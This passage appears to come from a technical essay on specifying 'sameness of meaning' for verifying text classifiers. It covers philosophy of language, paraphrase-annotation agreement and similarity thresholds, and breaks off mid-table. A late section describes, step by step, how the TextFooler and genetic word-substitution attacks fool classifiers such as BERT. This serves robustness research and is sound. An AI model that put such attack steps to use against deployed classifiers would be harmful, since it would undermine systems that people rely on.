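They also showed how to teach the distinction informally. Suppose a neighbour claims that his three-year-old understands Russell's theory of types, a difficult piece of logic. We wouldn't believe him, but if the child explained the theory and answered questions about it, we would have to admit that the neighbour was right. If he instead claims that his three-year-old is an adult, and insists that he means it literally, we don't know what he is claiming, and no child could prove him right. This explanation uses the difference between not believing someone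 and not understanding them, which is outside Quine's circle.

Grice and Strawson make a good case that "means the same" has a real use, but they acknowledge that their kind of explanation doesn't yield necessary and sufficient conditions. A person can learn from a few examples and go on to judge new cases, but a verifier can't prove a claim about every member of S(x) without those conditions.

### The indeterminacy of translation

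In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine argued that even a complete record of how people use language wouldn't determine what their words mean. He imagined a linguist studying a language unrelated to any known one. When a rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist can ask "Gavagai?" in various situations and note whether speakers assent.

Such tests reveal a pattern that Quine called the sentence's stimulus meaning. As the Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quine, Willard Van Orman* explains, stimulus meaning depends on which kinds of stimulation would prompt a person to assent to the sentence. Two sentences are stimulus-synonymous for a community if they have the same stimulus meaning for nearly every speaker. This definition of sameness avoids the circle because it refers only to behaviour.

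However, stimulus synonymy is not ordinary synonymy. Nearly everyone would assent to "Dogs exist" and to "Two and two make four" whatever they were shown, so these sentences are stimulus-synonymous. The rabbit tests also can't settle whether "gavagai" should be translated as "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", because whenever a rabbit is present, so are attached parts of a rabbit. Further questions, such as whether this gavagai is the same as that one, help only if the linguist already knows how to translate "same", and the linguist can adjust that translation to fit either choice. Quine concluded that two complete translation manuals could fit everything speakers are disposed to say and still conflict, and that there would be no fact about which was correct.

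The indeterminacy of translation is a stronger claim than the circle argument. Grice and Strawson maintained that a notion may describe something real even if nobody can define it without circularity. But if translation is indeterminate, no facts determine which sentences mean the same.

The linguist Noam Chomsky pressed a main objection, that every scientific theory goes beyond its evidence. Physicists can also construct rival theories that fit the same observations, but they don't conclude that there are no physical facts. Quine replied that even all the physical facts together wouldn't settle which translation is correct. They disagreed about whether anything besides behaviour, such as how a speaker's mind represents rabbits, helps determine what the speaker means. Quine thought not, but someone who studies those representations has little reason to agree.

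The rabbit example would matter little to an engineer. If speakers assent to two translations in exactly the same situations, a system that must give the right warning in each situation can usually treat the translations alike.

### What linguists find in near-synonyms

Exact synonyms are rare, if they exist at all, according to Edmonds and Hirst's *Near-Synonymy and Lexical Choice* (2002). They are mostly limited to technical terms and differences between dialects, such as American "underwear" and British "pants", and swapping even these changes the style of a sentence. When two words do mean the same thing, one tends to fall out of use or take on a slightly different meaning.

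Near-synonyms, by contrast, are everywhere. They share a core meaning and differ in other ways, such as emphasis. For example, "enemy" stresses antagonism, while "foe" stresses active fighting. Edmonds and Hirst draw many of their examples from dictionaries that explain such differences, so the evidence consists mainly of lexicographers' judgements. Some of these differences would matter for one task but not for another:

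| Words | Difference | A task in which it matters |
|---|---|---|
| lie, untruth | A lie is deliberate, while someone may tell an untruth out of ignorance. | Deciding whether a text accuses someone of deceit |
| drunk, inebriated | "Inebriated" is more formal. | Matching the tone of an official letter |
| skinny, slim | "Skinny" is disparaging and "slim" is complimentary. | Classifying sentiment |
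| die, pass away | People pass away, but cattle and plants don't. | Checking whether a sentence is natural English |

Near-synonyms are also a problem for Church's translation test. The German word "Wald" covers what English speakers call a forest and some of what they call woods. "We walked through the forest" and "We walked through the woods" can therefore have the same German translation, although a forest is typically larger and wilder. Identical translations may show only that the other language doesn't distinguish between the two meanings.

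Edmonds and Hirst conclude that whether two words count as synonyms depends on how much detail one uses to describe their meanings. If the description is so coarse that every word denotes a "thing", all words are synonyms, and if it is fine enough, perhaps none are. They suggest grouping words by concepts that several languages have words for, which would put "error", "mistake" and "blunder" together and treat their differences as finer detail. This suits translation software, one of their aims, but it would suit a sentiment classifier badly because it would also group "skinny" with "slim".

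### Sameness for a stated purpose

If exact synonymy is unavailable, a specification can still require two texts to be interchangeable for a particular purpose. Even Quine allowed something similar, noting that two definitions of a term can serve equally well in the contexts that matter for a given task but not be synonymous, because they differ in other contexts.

One can write this condition down by naming the contexts and the result that matters in them. Let C be the set of contexts for some purpose, and let v(c, x) be the relevant result of using text x in context c. Then x and x' are the same for that purpose if

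v(c, x) = v(c, x') for every c in C.

For the pharmacy's assistant, a context could be a customer's health, the drug they bought and what they have drunk, and the result could be the correct advice. "Is it safe to take these analgesics with a glass of wine?" then counts as the same question as the original, because the correct advice is the same in every context. The question about water counts as a different question, because the correct advice differs in some contexts.

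The choice of C and v determines how strict the condition is. If C includes questions about spelling, no two different texts meet it. If v records only the correct label for one task, the condition requires only that a change preserve that label. Because the results must be equal, any chain of permitted changes is also permitted, whereas small differences can add up over a chain of near-synonyms.

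This definition avoids the arguments of Mates and Goodman by leaving out contexts that don't matter, but someone has to decide which those are. Linsky similarly complained that the ordinary-language philosophers called words synonymous for certain purposes without giving a careful and complete account of how that works. The specification also has to state the purpose, since a set of contexts that suits one task may not suit another.

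## How context changes what a sentence means

The previous section's definition of sameness for a purpose compares two texts in each context c. A perturbation set S(x) is a set of strings that does not depend on c. Defining it as "the strings that mean the same as x" therefore assumes that x means the same thing in every context. This assumption is clearly false for some words, and several philosophers have argued that it is false for nearly all sentences.

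### Words whose reference shifts

Philosophers use the term "indexicals" for words such as "I", "you", "here", "now" and "that", which refer to different things on different occasions. An indexical such as "you" has one meaning that can pick out anyone, so it isn't ambiguous like "bank", which has a few separate meanings.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals* describes the most influential account, in which David Kaplan distinguishes two kinds of meaning. The character of an expression is its fixed rule of use, such as the rule that "I" refers to the speaker. Its content is what the rule yields on a particular occasion. When Mary and John each say "I am a philosopher", the character is the same but the content differs, because each is talking about a different person, so one may be right and the other wrong. In Kaplan's theory, a context supplies at least a speaker, a time,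 a place and a possible world, which is a complete way things could be. The content of an expression x therefore depends on both x and the context c, and can be written as m(x, c) instead of m(x).

Kaplan, in *On the Logic of Demonstratives*, compares "I was insulted yesterday" with "David Kaplan is insulted on April 20, 1973". The two have roughly the same content if Kaplan utters the first on April 21, 1973, but not if someone else utters it or he utters it a day later. Whether the two sentences are paraphrases therefore depends on who utters the first and on what day.

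A text's content can also change without any edit. "I took two of these yesterday" refers to Sunday if a customer sends it on Monday, and to Tuesday if they send it again on Wednesday. Any sensible perturbation set on strings contains the original string, but even an exact copy can mean something different in a new conversation.

Kaplan's second sentence suggests fixing this by replacing each indexical with a name or a date. This works well for "I" and "tomorrow", because we only need to know who is speaking and when. It is harder for "that" and "she", which depend on what the speaker is pointing at or has in mind, and philosophers still disagree about which matters. Kaplan first emphasised the pointing gesture and later the intention behind it, but a speaker's intentions can conflict. Someone who says "he" may intend to refer both to Joe and to the man she sees, wrongly believing they are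 the same person.

### Searle's background and Travis's leaves

Many words besides indexicals may depend on context, so replacing only the indexicals may not be enough. A teacher who says "Every student has a pencil" usually means every student in her class, and "Tipper is ready" doesn't specify what Tipper is ready for.

Searle (1978), in *Literal meaning*, argued more generally that many sentences have definite truth conditions only against a background of assumptions, and that these assumptions could not all be part of the sentence's meaning. In one of his examples, a customer in a restaurant orders a steak with fried potatoes. The restaurant has not fulfilled the order if it delivers the steak to the customer's house encased in concrete, although nothing in the words rules this out. The customer could add "on a plate, at this table, not in concrete", but if Searle is right, no list of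 such conditions would be complete.

Charles Travis gave the best-known example of this kind. Pia's Japanese maple has russet leaves, and she paints them green. She then says that the leaves are green, which is true. A botanist phones to ask for green leaves for a study of leaf chemistry. Pia tells her that the leaves on her tree are green, and this time the statement is false. The leaves and the meaning of "green" stayed the same between the two remarks, and only the purpose of the conversation changed.

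Hansen's *Just What Is It That Makes Travis's Examples So Different, So Appealing?* explains the view behind the example, which Travis calls occasion-sensitivity. On this view, the meaning of a sentence limits what people can say with it, but what they say on a given occasion depends on how a reasonable judge would understand the words there. Travis denies that being reasonable amounts to taking account of some finite set of facts about the context.

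Travis's evidence is his own judgements about such stories, and Hansen lists reasons to distrust those judgements. Travis tells readers the verdict along with the story, and readers see both versions of each story side by side. In the leaves story, Pia also says "now" only the first time, so the two sentences differ slightly.

Hansen and Emmanuel Chemla therefore tested corrected versions, in which a friend asks Pia for green leaves, either for a stage set or for a study of leaf chemistry, and Pia answers yes or no. Participants saw the stories in random order and without any verdict. Their judgements still shifted with the purpose, as Travis had described, both in the stories about colour and in one about whether there is "milk in the refrigerator" when there is only a puddle of it. These shifts appeared even when participants were seeing a type of story for the first time. Sentences about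 what somebody knows showed a weaker effect, which was absent on first viewing.

Hansen cautions that the results don't prove the judgements reasonable. The results are still relevant to a specification, because the people who use a chat assistant are ordinary readers too.

Occasion-sensitivity affects paraphrase as well as truth. "The leaves are green" and "The leaves look green" are interchangeable for the friend with the stage set, but not for the chemist, who would count painted leaves as looking green without being green. Mathematics may be an exception. Hansen agrees that no occasion could make "The number is even" false of four, so context is less of a problem for a specification covering arithmetic questions than for one covering a pharmacy.

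### A content that stays the same

In *A Tall Tale*, Cappelen and Lepore defend the idea that a sentence has a content of its own, called its minimal content. They accept that obvious indexicals such as "I" and "now" depend on context, but argue that once it is settled what those refer to, a sentence expresses the same proposition on every occasion. On their view, "Rudolf is tall" always expresses the proposition that Rudolf is tall, whether the conversation is about giraffes or reindeer.

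Cappelen and Lepore base one of their arguments on how people report speech. If Sarah-Jane says "I went to Ottawa", Rich can't truthfully report this as "Sarah-Jane said that I went to Ottawa", because "I" now refers to Rich. But if she says "Rudolf is tall", he can report that she said Rudolf is tall, even if he doesn't know that Rudolf is a giraffe. They conclude that "tall" isn't context-sensitive, and explain the apparent differences in its meaning by separating a sentence's minimal content from what speakers assert with it. A speaker asserts indefinitely many things with one utterance, depending on an open-ended range of facts about the speaker, the audience and even the people who later report the remark. Some of these assertions may be incompatible with the minimal content.

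Cappelen and Lepore describe minimal content as what a speaker can expect others to grasp even if they are mistaken about the context or were never part of the conversation. This is their reply to the worry that minimal content may have no use if people care only about what a speaker asserts. Their description sounds promising for a specification, since a verifier that has only the text is in much the same position as someone who was never part of the conversation.

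However, minimal content is a poor guide to the correct response. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Liberating Content* discusses Cappelen and Lepore's view that two people who say "It's raining" at the same moment in different cities express the same minimal content but assert different things. A rule that messages with the same minimal content should get the same reply would treat a report of rain in Paris like a report of rain in Cairo. The rule would also leave out useful paraphrases, because "are green" and "look green" presumably differ in minimal content even when the difference doesn't matter to anyone in the conversation.

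It is also unclear what would make a minimal content true. In *Semantic Minimalism and Nonindexical Contextualism*, MacFarlane imagines someone watching ants who calls one of them big and later, when it squeezes into a crack, calls it small. If a bystander asks whether the ant is just plain big or just plain small, the question seems inappropriate, and even "I don't know" is the wrong answer. Yet if "big" and "small" always express the same two properties, the question should have an answer.

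Cappelen and Lepore say that a theory of meaning only has to state that "Rudolf is tall" is true if and only if Rudolf is tall, and doesn't have to explain what tallness is. This gives a verifier nothing to compute, though it may be a fair division of labour between linguists and metaphysicians. *Minimalism for dummies* takes a middle position, on which some sentences don't express a complete proposition even in a context, so a verifier would have no proposition to compare for those sentences.

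MacFarlane proposes keeping the single proposition but making its truth depend on both a possible world and a "counts-as" function, which settles what a thing must be like to count as tall, big or green. His niece Chiara is seven and four and a half feet tall. "Chiara is tall" is true under the function that fits a conversation about seven-year-olds, but false under the one that fits her basketball coach's discussion of who should play where. This precisely models how context affects truth, but MacFarlane says that the right function depends in complex ways on the topic, the speaker's intentions and other features of the context. He doesn't give a procedure for finding that function, which a specification would need.

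### What a speaker implies

Context also affects what people conclude from a sentence beyond its literal content. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, called such a conclusion an implicature. He observed that speakers normally expect each other to cooperate by being informative enough, truthful, relevant and clear. If a remark seems to fall short, the listener looks for an explanation that makes it cooperative. When a stranded driver says he is out of petrol and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner, the driver concludes that the garage may be open, although the passer-by hasn't said so.

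Suppose a programmer runs ten tests on a piece of software and reports one of two things to her manager:

- Some of the tests passed.
- Not none of the tests passed.

Both are literally true if at least one test passed, including if all ten did. But on hearing the first, the manager will probably conclude that some tests failed. "All of the tests passed" would have been more informative and just as easy to say, so the manager expects that the programmer would have said it if it were true. This conclusion isn't part of the literal meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "Some athletes smoke", to which a speaker can add "indeed, all do" without contradiction.

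The second report may not suggest the same thing as the first. Grice thought that an implicature usually survives when someone says the same thing in other words, except when the wording itself is a clue. A reviewer who writes that a singer "produced a series of sounds" matching the score of a song, instead of writing that the singer sang it, implies that the singing was dreadful. "Not none" is similarly odd when "some" was available, so the manager may take it to mean that very few tests passed, or that the programmer is correcting a colleague who claimed that none did.

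A program that records whether any test passed can therefore give the two reports the same label. Substituting one for the other is riskier in a message that someone will use to decide whether to release the software. A requirement that paraphrases have the same implicatures would be difficult to formalise. Grice held that a remark often has an open list of possible explanations, which leaves its implicature indefinite. Context can also remove an implicature. If the manager had asked only whether any tests passed, "some did" would be weaker evidence that others failed.

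### From S(x) to S(x, c)

If content depends on context, sameness of meaning is a relation between pairs, each consisting of a text and a context. The pairs (x, c) and (x', c') are equivalent if m(x, c) = m(x', c'). For rewordings within a single conversation, the context stays the same, and the ideal perturbation set is

S*(x, c) = all texts x' for which m(x', c) = m(x, c).

The robustness property then becomes

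f(x', c) = f(x, c) for every c in C and every x' in S(x, c),

where C is the set of contexts that the guarantee covers. The system f now needs c as an input. If it receives only x, it must give the same answer in every conversation in which someone sends x.

A pharmacy customer might ask "Can I take another one now?" or "Can I take another ibuprofen now?" Whether these are paraphrases depends on the customer's previous message:

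| Previous message | Likely meaning of "another one" | Paraphrases? |
|---|---|---|
| I took an ibuprofen at noon. | Another ibuprofen | Yes |
| I took an ibuprofen at noon and a sleeping pill at ten. | Another sleeping pill | No |

An engineer who wants a single set S(x) for both conversations has to choose which rewordings to include. If S(x) contains only those that work in every context in C, it excludes the question about ibuprofen and is under-inclusive for the first conversation. If it contains all those that work in at least one context, it is over-inclusive for the second. The condition in the previous section, v(c, x) = v(c, x') for every c in C, requires a rewording to work in every context. This is the safer choice, but adding contexts to C can then only remove rewordings from the set.

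Another option is to write the context into the text. The input would then be the whole conversation, the date and whatever the pharmacy knows about the customer, and the perturbation set would again be a set of strings. This handles the sleeping pill and many of Kaplan's examples, but not purposes that nobody has written down, such as why Pia's friend wants green leaves. If Searle and Travis are right, every written record leaves out something that could matter, so two situations with identical records could require different answers.

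The specification must therefore state which facts c records, which values those facts may take, and what is assumed about everything else. For the pharmacy, C might contain all conversations of up to ten messages in which an adult asks about their own medicines. One assumption might be that "wine" means ordinary alcoholic wine. Such assumptions are normal in formal verification, where Dreossi and colleagues include the environment in the statement of every problem. But the pharmacy can't use a formula to determine which contexts will arise with its customers, and a certificate for these conversations wouldn't apply to a parent asking about a child's dose.

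## How far people agree that two sentences are paraphrases

Researchers have no formula for sameness of meaning, so they usually ask people to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. A panel's judgments can define a perturbation set only if another panel would give nearly the same ones. Most of the evidence on how far people agree comes from large corpora of sentence pairs, which people labelled for use in training and testing language systems.

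### What linguists accept

Strictly defined, a paraphrase has exactly the same meaning as the original. *What Is a Paraphrase?* (Bhagat and Hovy, 2013) reports that linguists mostly accept approximately the same meaning, and calls such pairs quasi-paraphrases. For example, it allows "cram in" to replace "seat" in "The school said that their buses seat 40 students each", although "cram in" implies criticism of the school.

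Bhagat and Hovy sorted quasi-paraphrases into 25 kinds of change. They collected ten sentence pairs for each kind and asked two annotators whether the pairs were paraphrases. The table gives their examples of six kinds, with the share of each kind's test pairs that the annotators accepted.

| Kind of change | Illustration | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Verb to noun | The police interrogated the suspects. / The police subjected the suspects to an interrogation. | 100% |
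| Synonym | Google bought YouTube. / Google acquired YouTube. | 95% |
| Active to passive | Pat loves Chris. / Chris is loved by Pat. | 85% |
| Modality | Google must buy YouTube. / Google bought YouTube. | 80% |
| Possible consequence | Google is in talks to buy YouTube. / Google bought YouTube. | 70% |
| Device for its user | The pilot took off despite the stormy weather. / The same sentence with "plane" instead of "pilot". | 30% |

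A single vote changes these figures by five percentage points, so only large differences mean much. The annotators' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.66, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Several of these changes would be errors in a perturbation set. A company that is in talks to buy another hasn't bought it, and a question-answering system has to distinguish the two. Deleting the bad kinds from the list wouldn't fix this, because the same kind of change can preserve the meaning of one sentence and alter that of another. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, points out that "My chihuahua is sick" and "My dog is sick" are often interchangeable, but someone who dislikes chihuahuas may love other dogs. Bhagat and Hovy expected the useful kinds of paraphrase to depend on the application.

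### Yes-or-no judgements

The Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus contains 5,801 pairs of sentences from news stories. A program picked likely pairs, and two judges decided whether each was "semantically equivalent" (Dolan and Brockett, 2005, *Automatically Constructing a Corpus of Sentential Paraphrases*). A third judge settled disagreements, and 67% of the pairs were judged equivalent. The first two judges agreed on 84% of the pairs. Two people who said yes to 67% of the pairs at random would agree on about 56%, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was lower, at 0.62.

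Dolan and Brockett asked people only whether two sentences "mean the same thing" at a high level. Under this standard, a report that US scientists had sequenced the genome of an oak-killing fungus counted as a paraphrase of one that named the institute and the day of the announcement. They chose a loose standard because a strict one would have left them with near-copies, such as two sentences that differ mainly in that one uses "however" and the other uses "but".

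Dolan and Brockett also tried to make the task more exact, and agreement fell. A checkbox for pairs in which one sentence fully entails the other frustrated the judges and slowed them down. When Dolan and Brockett listed grammatical differences that shouldn't count against equivalence, agreement collapsed in most cases. One firm rule, to treat a pronoun and the full name it stands for as equivalent, did help. There were only three judges, and Dolan and Brockett thought that more practice and discussion would bring them closer together. Still, the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to extract a definition from such judges, since they agreed more when the notion of equivalence was left vague.

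Quora Question Pairs is much larger, with about 400,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora, each labelled as duplicate or not. These labels are closer to a test of shared intent than of shared meaning, because two questions can differ in content and still need only one page of answers. The corpus has few pairs with nearly the same wording but different meanings. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) reports that about 1,000 of the pairs consist of the same words in a different order, and that only 20% of those are not paraphrases. A classifier trained on the corpus was right on over 90% of ordinary Quora pairs but on only 33% of the reordered questions that Zhang and colleagues wrote to test it.

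Zhang and colleagues' own corpus, PAWS, includes the missing cases. A program swapped words within a sentence, turning "Can a bad person become good?" into "Can a good person become bad?", or translated a sentence into German and back. Five annotators then voted yes or no on whether each pair were paraphrases. Among the pairs with swapped words, individual votes matched the majority 92.0% of the time for Quora questions and 94.7% for sentences from Wikipedia. These figures are higher than Microsoft's partly because of how Zhang and colleagues measured agreement. At least three of five yes-or-no votes always match the majority, so the figure can't fall below 60%.

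PAWS includes only pairs on which at least four of the five annotators agreed, a rule that removed about 12% of the swapped Quora pairs and 8% of those from Wikipedia. One excluded pair consists of the question why 20th-century music is so different from 21st-century music, and the same question with the centuries swapped. Two annotators called these paraphrases. That is reasonable, since a difference holds in both directions, but each version also suggests which century's music needs explaining. Accuracy on PAWS therefore measures how well a classifier handles pairs that people found easy to judge.

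### Ratings from 0 to 5

In the Semantic Textual Similarity benchmark, judges rate pairs of sentences on a scale from 0 to 5 instead of answering yes or no. Cer and colleagues (2017), in *SemEval-2017 Task 1*, designed the scale for judges with no training in linguistics. A 5 means that two sentences are equivalent and a 0 that they have nothing in common. A pair gets a 4 if only unimportant details differ and a 3 if important information differs or is missing. Judges have to decide which details are important without a stated purpose to guide them.

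Five crowd workers rated each pair of sentences, and the published score is their average. Cer and colleagues didn't report how well the workers agreed, according to *Contextualizing the Limits of Model & Evaluation Dataset Curation on Semantic Similarity* (2023), a study of semantic similarity datasets. To get yes-or-no labels, that study counted any score of at least 3 as similar, so a pair could count as similar even if important information differed.

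An average of 3 can mean that all five workers chose 3, or that one chose 1 and the others 3.5. Wang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Collective Human Opinions in Semantic Textual Similarity*, had fifteen language-technology researchers rate some of the benchmark's pairs again:

| Pair | Published score | New ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya Supreme Court upholds election result. / Kenya SC upholds election result. | 5.0 | 4.5 to 5.0 |
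| A man is carrying a canoe with a dog. / A version in which the dog carries the man, who is in a canoe. | 1.8 | 0.0 to 3.5 |
| Someone is grating a carrot. / A woman is grating an orange food. | 2.5 | 0.5 to 4.5 |

The new averages for the last two pairs, 1.7 and 2.4, nearly match the published scores, so an average can be stable even when raters disagree widely. A cut-off of 3 would exclude the carrot pair, although six of the fifteen researchers rated it 3 or higher.

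Some of the spread comes from how people use the scale. *Rethinking Crowd Sourcing for Semantic Similarity* (Solomon, Cohn and colleagues, 2021) found that some annotators treat similarity as yes-or-no. *Studying the role of named entities for content preservation in text style transfer* (Babakov, 2022) cites a study with five similarity labels in which agreement was only 0.34 on another chance-corrected measure, and uses three labels instead.

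### Disagreement that more judges do not remove

If people disagreed only because they were careless, a large group of careful judges would settle on one answer. The most thorough test of this used natural language inference, the task of judging whether one text follows from another. Paraphrases in the strict sense follow from each other, so disagreement about inference also leads to disagreement about paraphrase.

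Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, showed each of 500 sentence pairs to 50 people. The raters assumed that the first sentence was true and moved a slider to show how likely this made the second. After removing unreliable raters, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted two models to some of each pair's ratings and tested them on ten held-back ratings. The first model was a single bell curve, which is what random error around one true answer would produce, and the second was a mixture that could have several peaks.

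The mixture had a substantial second peak for 20% of the pairs, and overall the mixtures predicted the held-back ratings better. For instance, people disagreed about whether swatting something has to be forceful. On most of the other pairs, people largely agreed on one answer.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's results give little support to the idea that people disagree because context is missing, or that writing it into the text will make them agree. In a further set of questions, the variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 for single words to 0.41 for sentences containing those words and 0.56 for sentences within a paragraph. The researchers call this result exploratory, since longer texts are also more tiring to judge, and the evidence for separate peaks in the ratings didn't increase between the sentences and the paragraphs.

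In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, Nie and colleagues (2020) describe ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 ratings per example. For two of its three parts, they chose examples on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed. The dataset is therefore useful for studying disagreement but a poor guide to how common it is. Wang and colleagues cite it as evidence that some disagreement is inherent in the task.

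Wang and colleagues found the same for similarity ratings in their own study. Four trained annotators rated 14,951 pairs of Chinese sentences. For about 60% of the pairs, the standard deviation of the four ratings was at most half a point. Fifteen more people then rated the other 6,051 pairs, the contested ones. On a sample of contested pairs, the ratings stayed widely spread as the panel grew from four to nineteen, while on a sample of uncontested pairs they stayed close together. The ratings had a substantial second peak for only about 11% of the contested pairs in a test set, so opinions usually varied over a broad range rather than splitting into two camps. The study used pairs picked because they were expected to be ambiguous, so contested pairs are presumably rarer in ordinary text.

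### Naming the aspect

Two judges may agree about every detail of a pair and still rate it differently because they care about different details. Deshpande, Jimenez and colleagues (2023), in *C-STS*, express this as a weighted average. If sim_i is the similarity of two sentences in aspect i, and a judge gives that aspect the weight w_i, the judge's overall rating is

w_1 · sim_1 + w_2 · sim_2 + … , where the weights add up to 1.

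In one of their pairs, the first sentence describes an older man standing with a glass of wine between two women, and the second describes a group gathered around a table of bottles and glasses. On a scale from 1 to 5, the pair scores 5 for the people's demeanour and 1 for the number of bottles. If these were the only two aspects, a judge who gave demeanour three quarters of the weight would rate the pair 4, and a judge with the opposite weights would rate it 2, without either making a mistake.

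Deshpande and colleagues therefore named one aspect for each rating and collected 18,908 ratings. Three annotators judged a sample of 100 and reached a kappa of 0.61. This is fairly good agreement, but no better than the Microsoft judges reached on a yes-or-no question with a vague instruction, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

Tu, Xu and colleagues (2024) relabelled the validation part of this dataset for *Linguistically Conditioned Semantic Textual Similarity*, and 55% of the labels changed. They found errors, but also aspects that didn't determine an answer. The aspect "the table" could refer to a table's type, shape or size, and "the colour of the animal" has no answer if one sentence doesn't mention a colour. Judges also differed over how much to infer, such as whether a toilet and a sink make a room a bathroom. Tu and colleagues added rules for these cases, so some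 of the labels changed because of the new rules rather than because the originals were errors.

They also compared GPT-3.5 with the human judges. The model answered a question about the named aspect for each sentence, and a program measured how similar the two answers were. These similarity scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the second panel's labels, slightly higher than the 0.49 for the first panel's labels. This makes the model a useful substitute for a panel, but its scores are still judged against the second panel's labels.

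Wahle reports a clearer advantage for language models in detecting plagiarism, with 89.6% accuracy on passages from Wikipedia, compared with 78.4% for people. Whether a passage is plagiarized depends on where it came from, so a researcher can count how often people get it wrong. But a judgment that two sentences mean the same thing can be checked only against other judgments.

### Ten judges and three rules

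In this invented example, ten people vote on whether each of four questions means the same as "Is it safe to take these painkillers with a glass of wine?"

| Question | Votes for "same" | Majority | At least 80% | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can I safely take these painkillers with a glass of wine? | 10 | In | In | In |
| Is it OK to have a glass of wine while taking these painkillers? | 9 | In | In | Out |
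| Should I avoid wine while I'm on these painkillers? | 6 | In | Out | Out |
| Is it safe to take these painkillers with a glass of water? | 0 | Out | Out | Out |

Six of the ten judges think the third question expresses the same worry as the original. The other four object that answering yes to one question means answering no to the other, and that "wine" covers more than a single glass. If the pharmacy's classifier returns "warn" for the first two rewordings but not for the third, it is robust under the 80% rule and under unanimity but not under the majority rule, even though the classifier and the judges' opinions are the same in each case.

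A panel's verdict also depends on which judges happen to be chosen. If exactly 60% of all potential judges would accept the third question, a new panel of ten would have only a 63% chance of giving it a majority, and a 17% chance of giving it eight or more votes. Unanimity also becomes a stricter test as the panel grows. A rewording that 99% of people accept has a 90% chance of being accepted by everyone on a panel of ten, but only a 37% chance on a panel of a hundred.

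The weaker rules also cause trouble when researchers combine judgements. Zhang and colleagues enlarged PAWS by assuming that two paraphrases of the same sentence are paraphrases of each other. If six of ten judges accept one rewording and six accept another, as few as two may accept both, so the assumption may have the support of only two judges. If eight accept each rewording, at least six accept both.

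The pharmacy might avoid the dispute by asking the judges whether a text calls for a warning about alcohol. All ten could agree that the third question does, even if they disagree about its meaning. That judgement is enough if the guarantee covers only the warning. The experience with named aspects suggests that a narrower question helps only when it has a definite answer for every text, and the question about the warning mostly does.

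### Keeping to the clear cases

A specification could also leave out contested pairs, since many pairs are clear. Annotators gave consistent ratings to 60% of the pairs that Wang and colleagues had picked for their ambiguity. Zhang and colleagues required four votes out of five and lost only about a tenth of their pairs. A guarantee about the clear cases would still be useful, and few people would dispute what it covered.

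A strict definition of paraphrase excludes some rewordings, probably the ones that matter most. Dolan and Brockett found that requiring strict equivalence left them with sentences that barely differed, while the more interesting paraphrases usually differed slightly in content. Customers will still phrase questions in ways whose equivalence is disputed, whether or not the certificate covers them.

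Someone also has to recognise the clear cases. Wang and colleagues tested whether models are less certain about the pairs that people disagree on more, and found almost no relation, with correlations between −0.07 and 0.24. The models were small by today's standards, and researchers are still working on the problem. *SHALA-LLM* (2026), for example, uses ChaosNLI's ratings in work on training large language models with ambiguous labels.

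A panel can judge every text itself, without relying on a model, only if the list is short. But for a short list the pharmacy doesn't need a proof, because it can run the classifier on every text. Proofs are useful for sets too large for this, and even the first section's example, a sentence with six replaceable words, had 15,625 versions. Zhang and colleagues' annotators took about 24 seconds per judgement. At that rate, five judges would need about 520 hours in total to check every version of that sentence.

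## Similarity thresholds and grammar checks as definitions

Unlike a panel of people, a program can score a pair of texts almost instantly, so researchers who attack text classifiers usually let a program decide which changes are valid. The most common rule accepts an altered text x' if

Sim(x, x') ≥ ε,

where Sim is a similarity score and ε is a fixed minimum. Many attacks add grammar checks, for example that a new word must be the same part of speech as the word it replaces. Together, these rules define a perturbation set S(x).

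### How two attacks use the rule

The score usually comes from an embedding, which maps each text to a vector. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

TextFooler, an attack that Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) present in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, uses such scores twice, once for words and once for sentences:

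1. It deletes each word in turn to find out which ones the classifier relies on most, and starts with those.
2. It looks up the 50 nearest words in an embedding and keeps those whose cosine with the old word is at least 0.7.
3. It discards candidates that are a different part of speech.
4. It puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and converts the sentence to a vector with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model trained for that purpose. It keeps the candidate if the sentence similarity is above ε.
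5. If any surviving candidate changes the classifier's answer, it picks the one with the highest similarity. Otherwise, it picks the one that most lowers the classifier's confidence and goes on to the next word.

One experiment tested TextFooler on BERT, a 2018 language model, trained here to classify short film reviews. TextFooler cut the model's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing about one word in six.

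The genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues keeps 60 altered versions of a text and repeatedly combines and changes the most successful ones. A replacement must be among the eight nearest neighbours of the original word and within a distance of 0.5. A language model then ranks the candidates by how well they fit the surrounding words, and the attack keeps the best four. The attack may change at most 20% of the words in a review, but it doesn't score the similarity of whole texts.

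Both teams asked people to label the sentiment of altered film reviews, and in each study about 92% of the labels matched the original sentiment. Alzantot and colleagues also asked people to rate how much the altered reviews differed from the originals, from 1 for "very similar" to 4 for "very different". They describe the average rating of 2.23 as a small difference, but it is close to the middle of the scale.

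Jin and colleagues list some of TextFooler's errors. TextFooler turned "One man shows the ransom money to the other" into "One man testify the ransom money to the other", because "testify" is close to another sense of "show". They also warn about changes such as "kid" to "girl". A film review may keep its sentiment after this change, but "a girl is running" doesn't follow from a sentence about a running kid.

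### Why "similar enough" is not an equivalence

The condition m(x') = m(x) defines an equivalence relation, so if x means the same as x' and x' means the same as x'', then x means the same as x''. This property, called transitivity, fails for a similarity threshold.

Suppose ε is 0.9, and six sentences x₀ to x₅ have vectors in one plane, each 20 degrees further round than the one before. Neighbouring sentences have a cosine of 0.94, so each is similar enough to the next. But the similarity to x₀ falls quickly:

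| Sentence | Angle from x₀ | Cosine with x₀ | At least 0.9? |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 20° | 0.94 | Yes |
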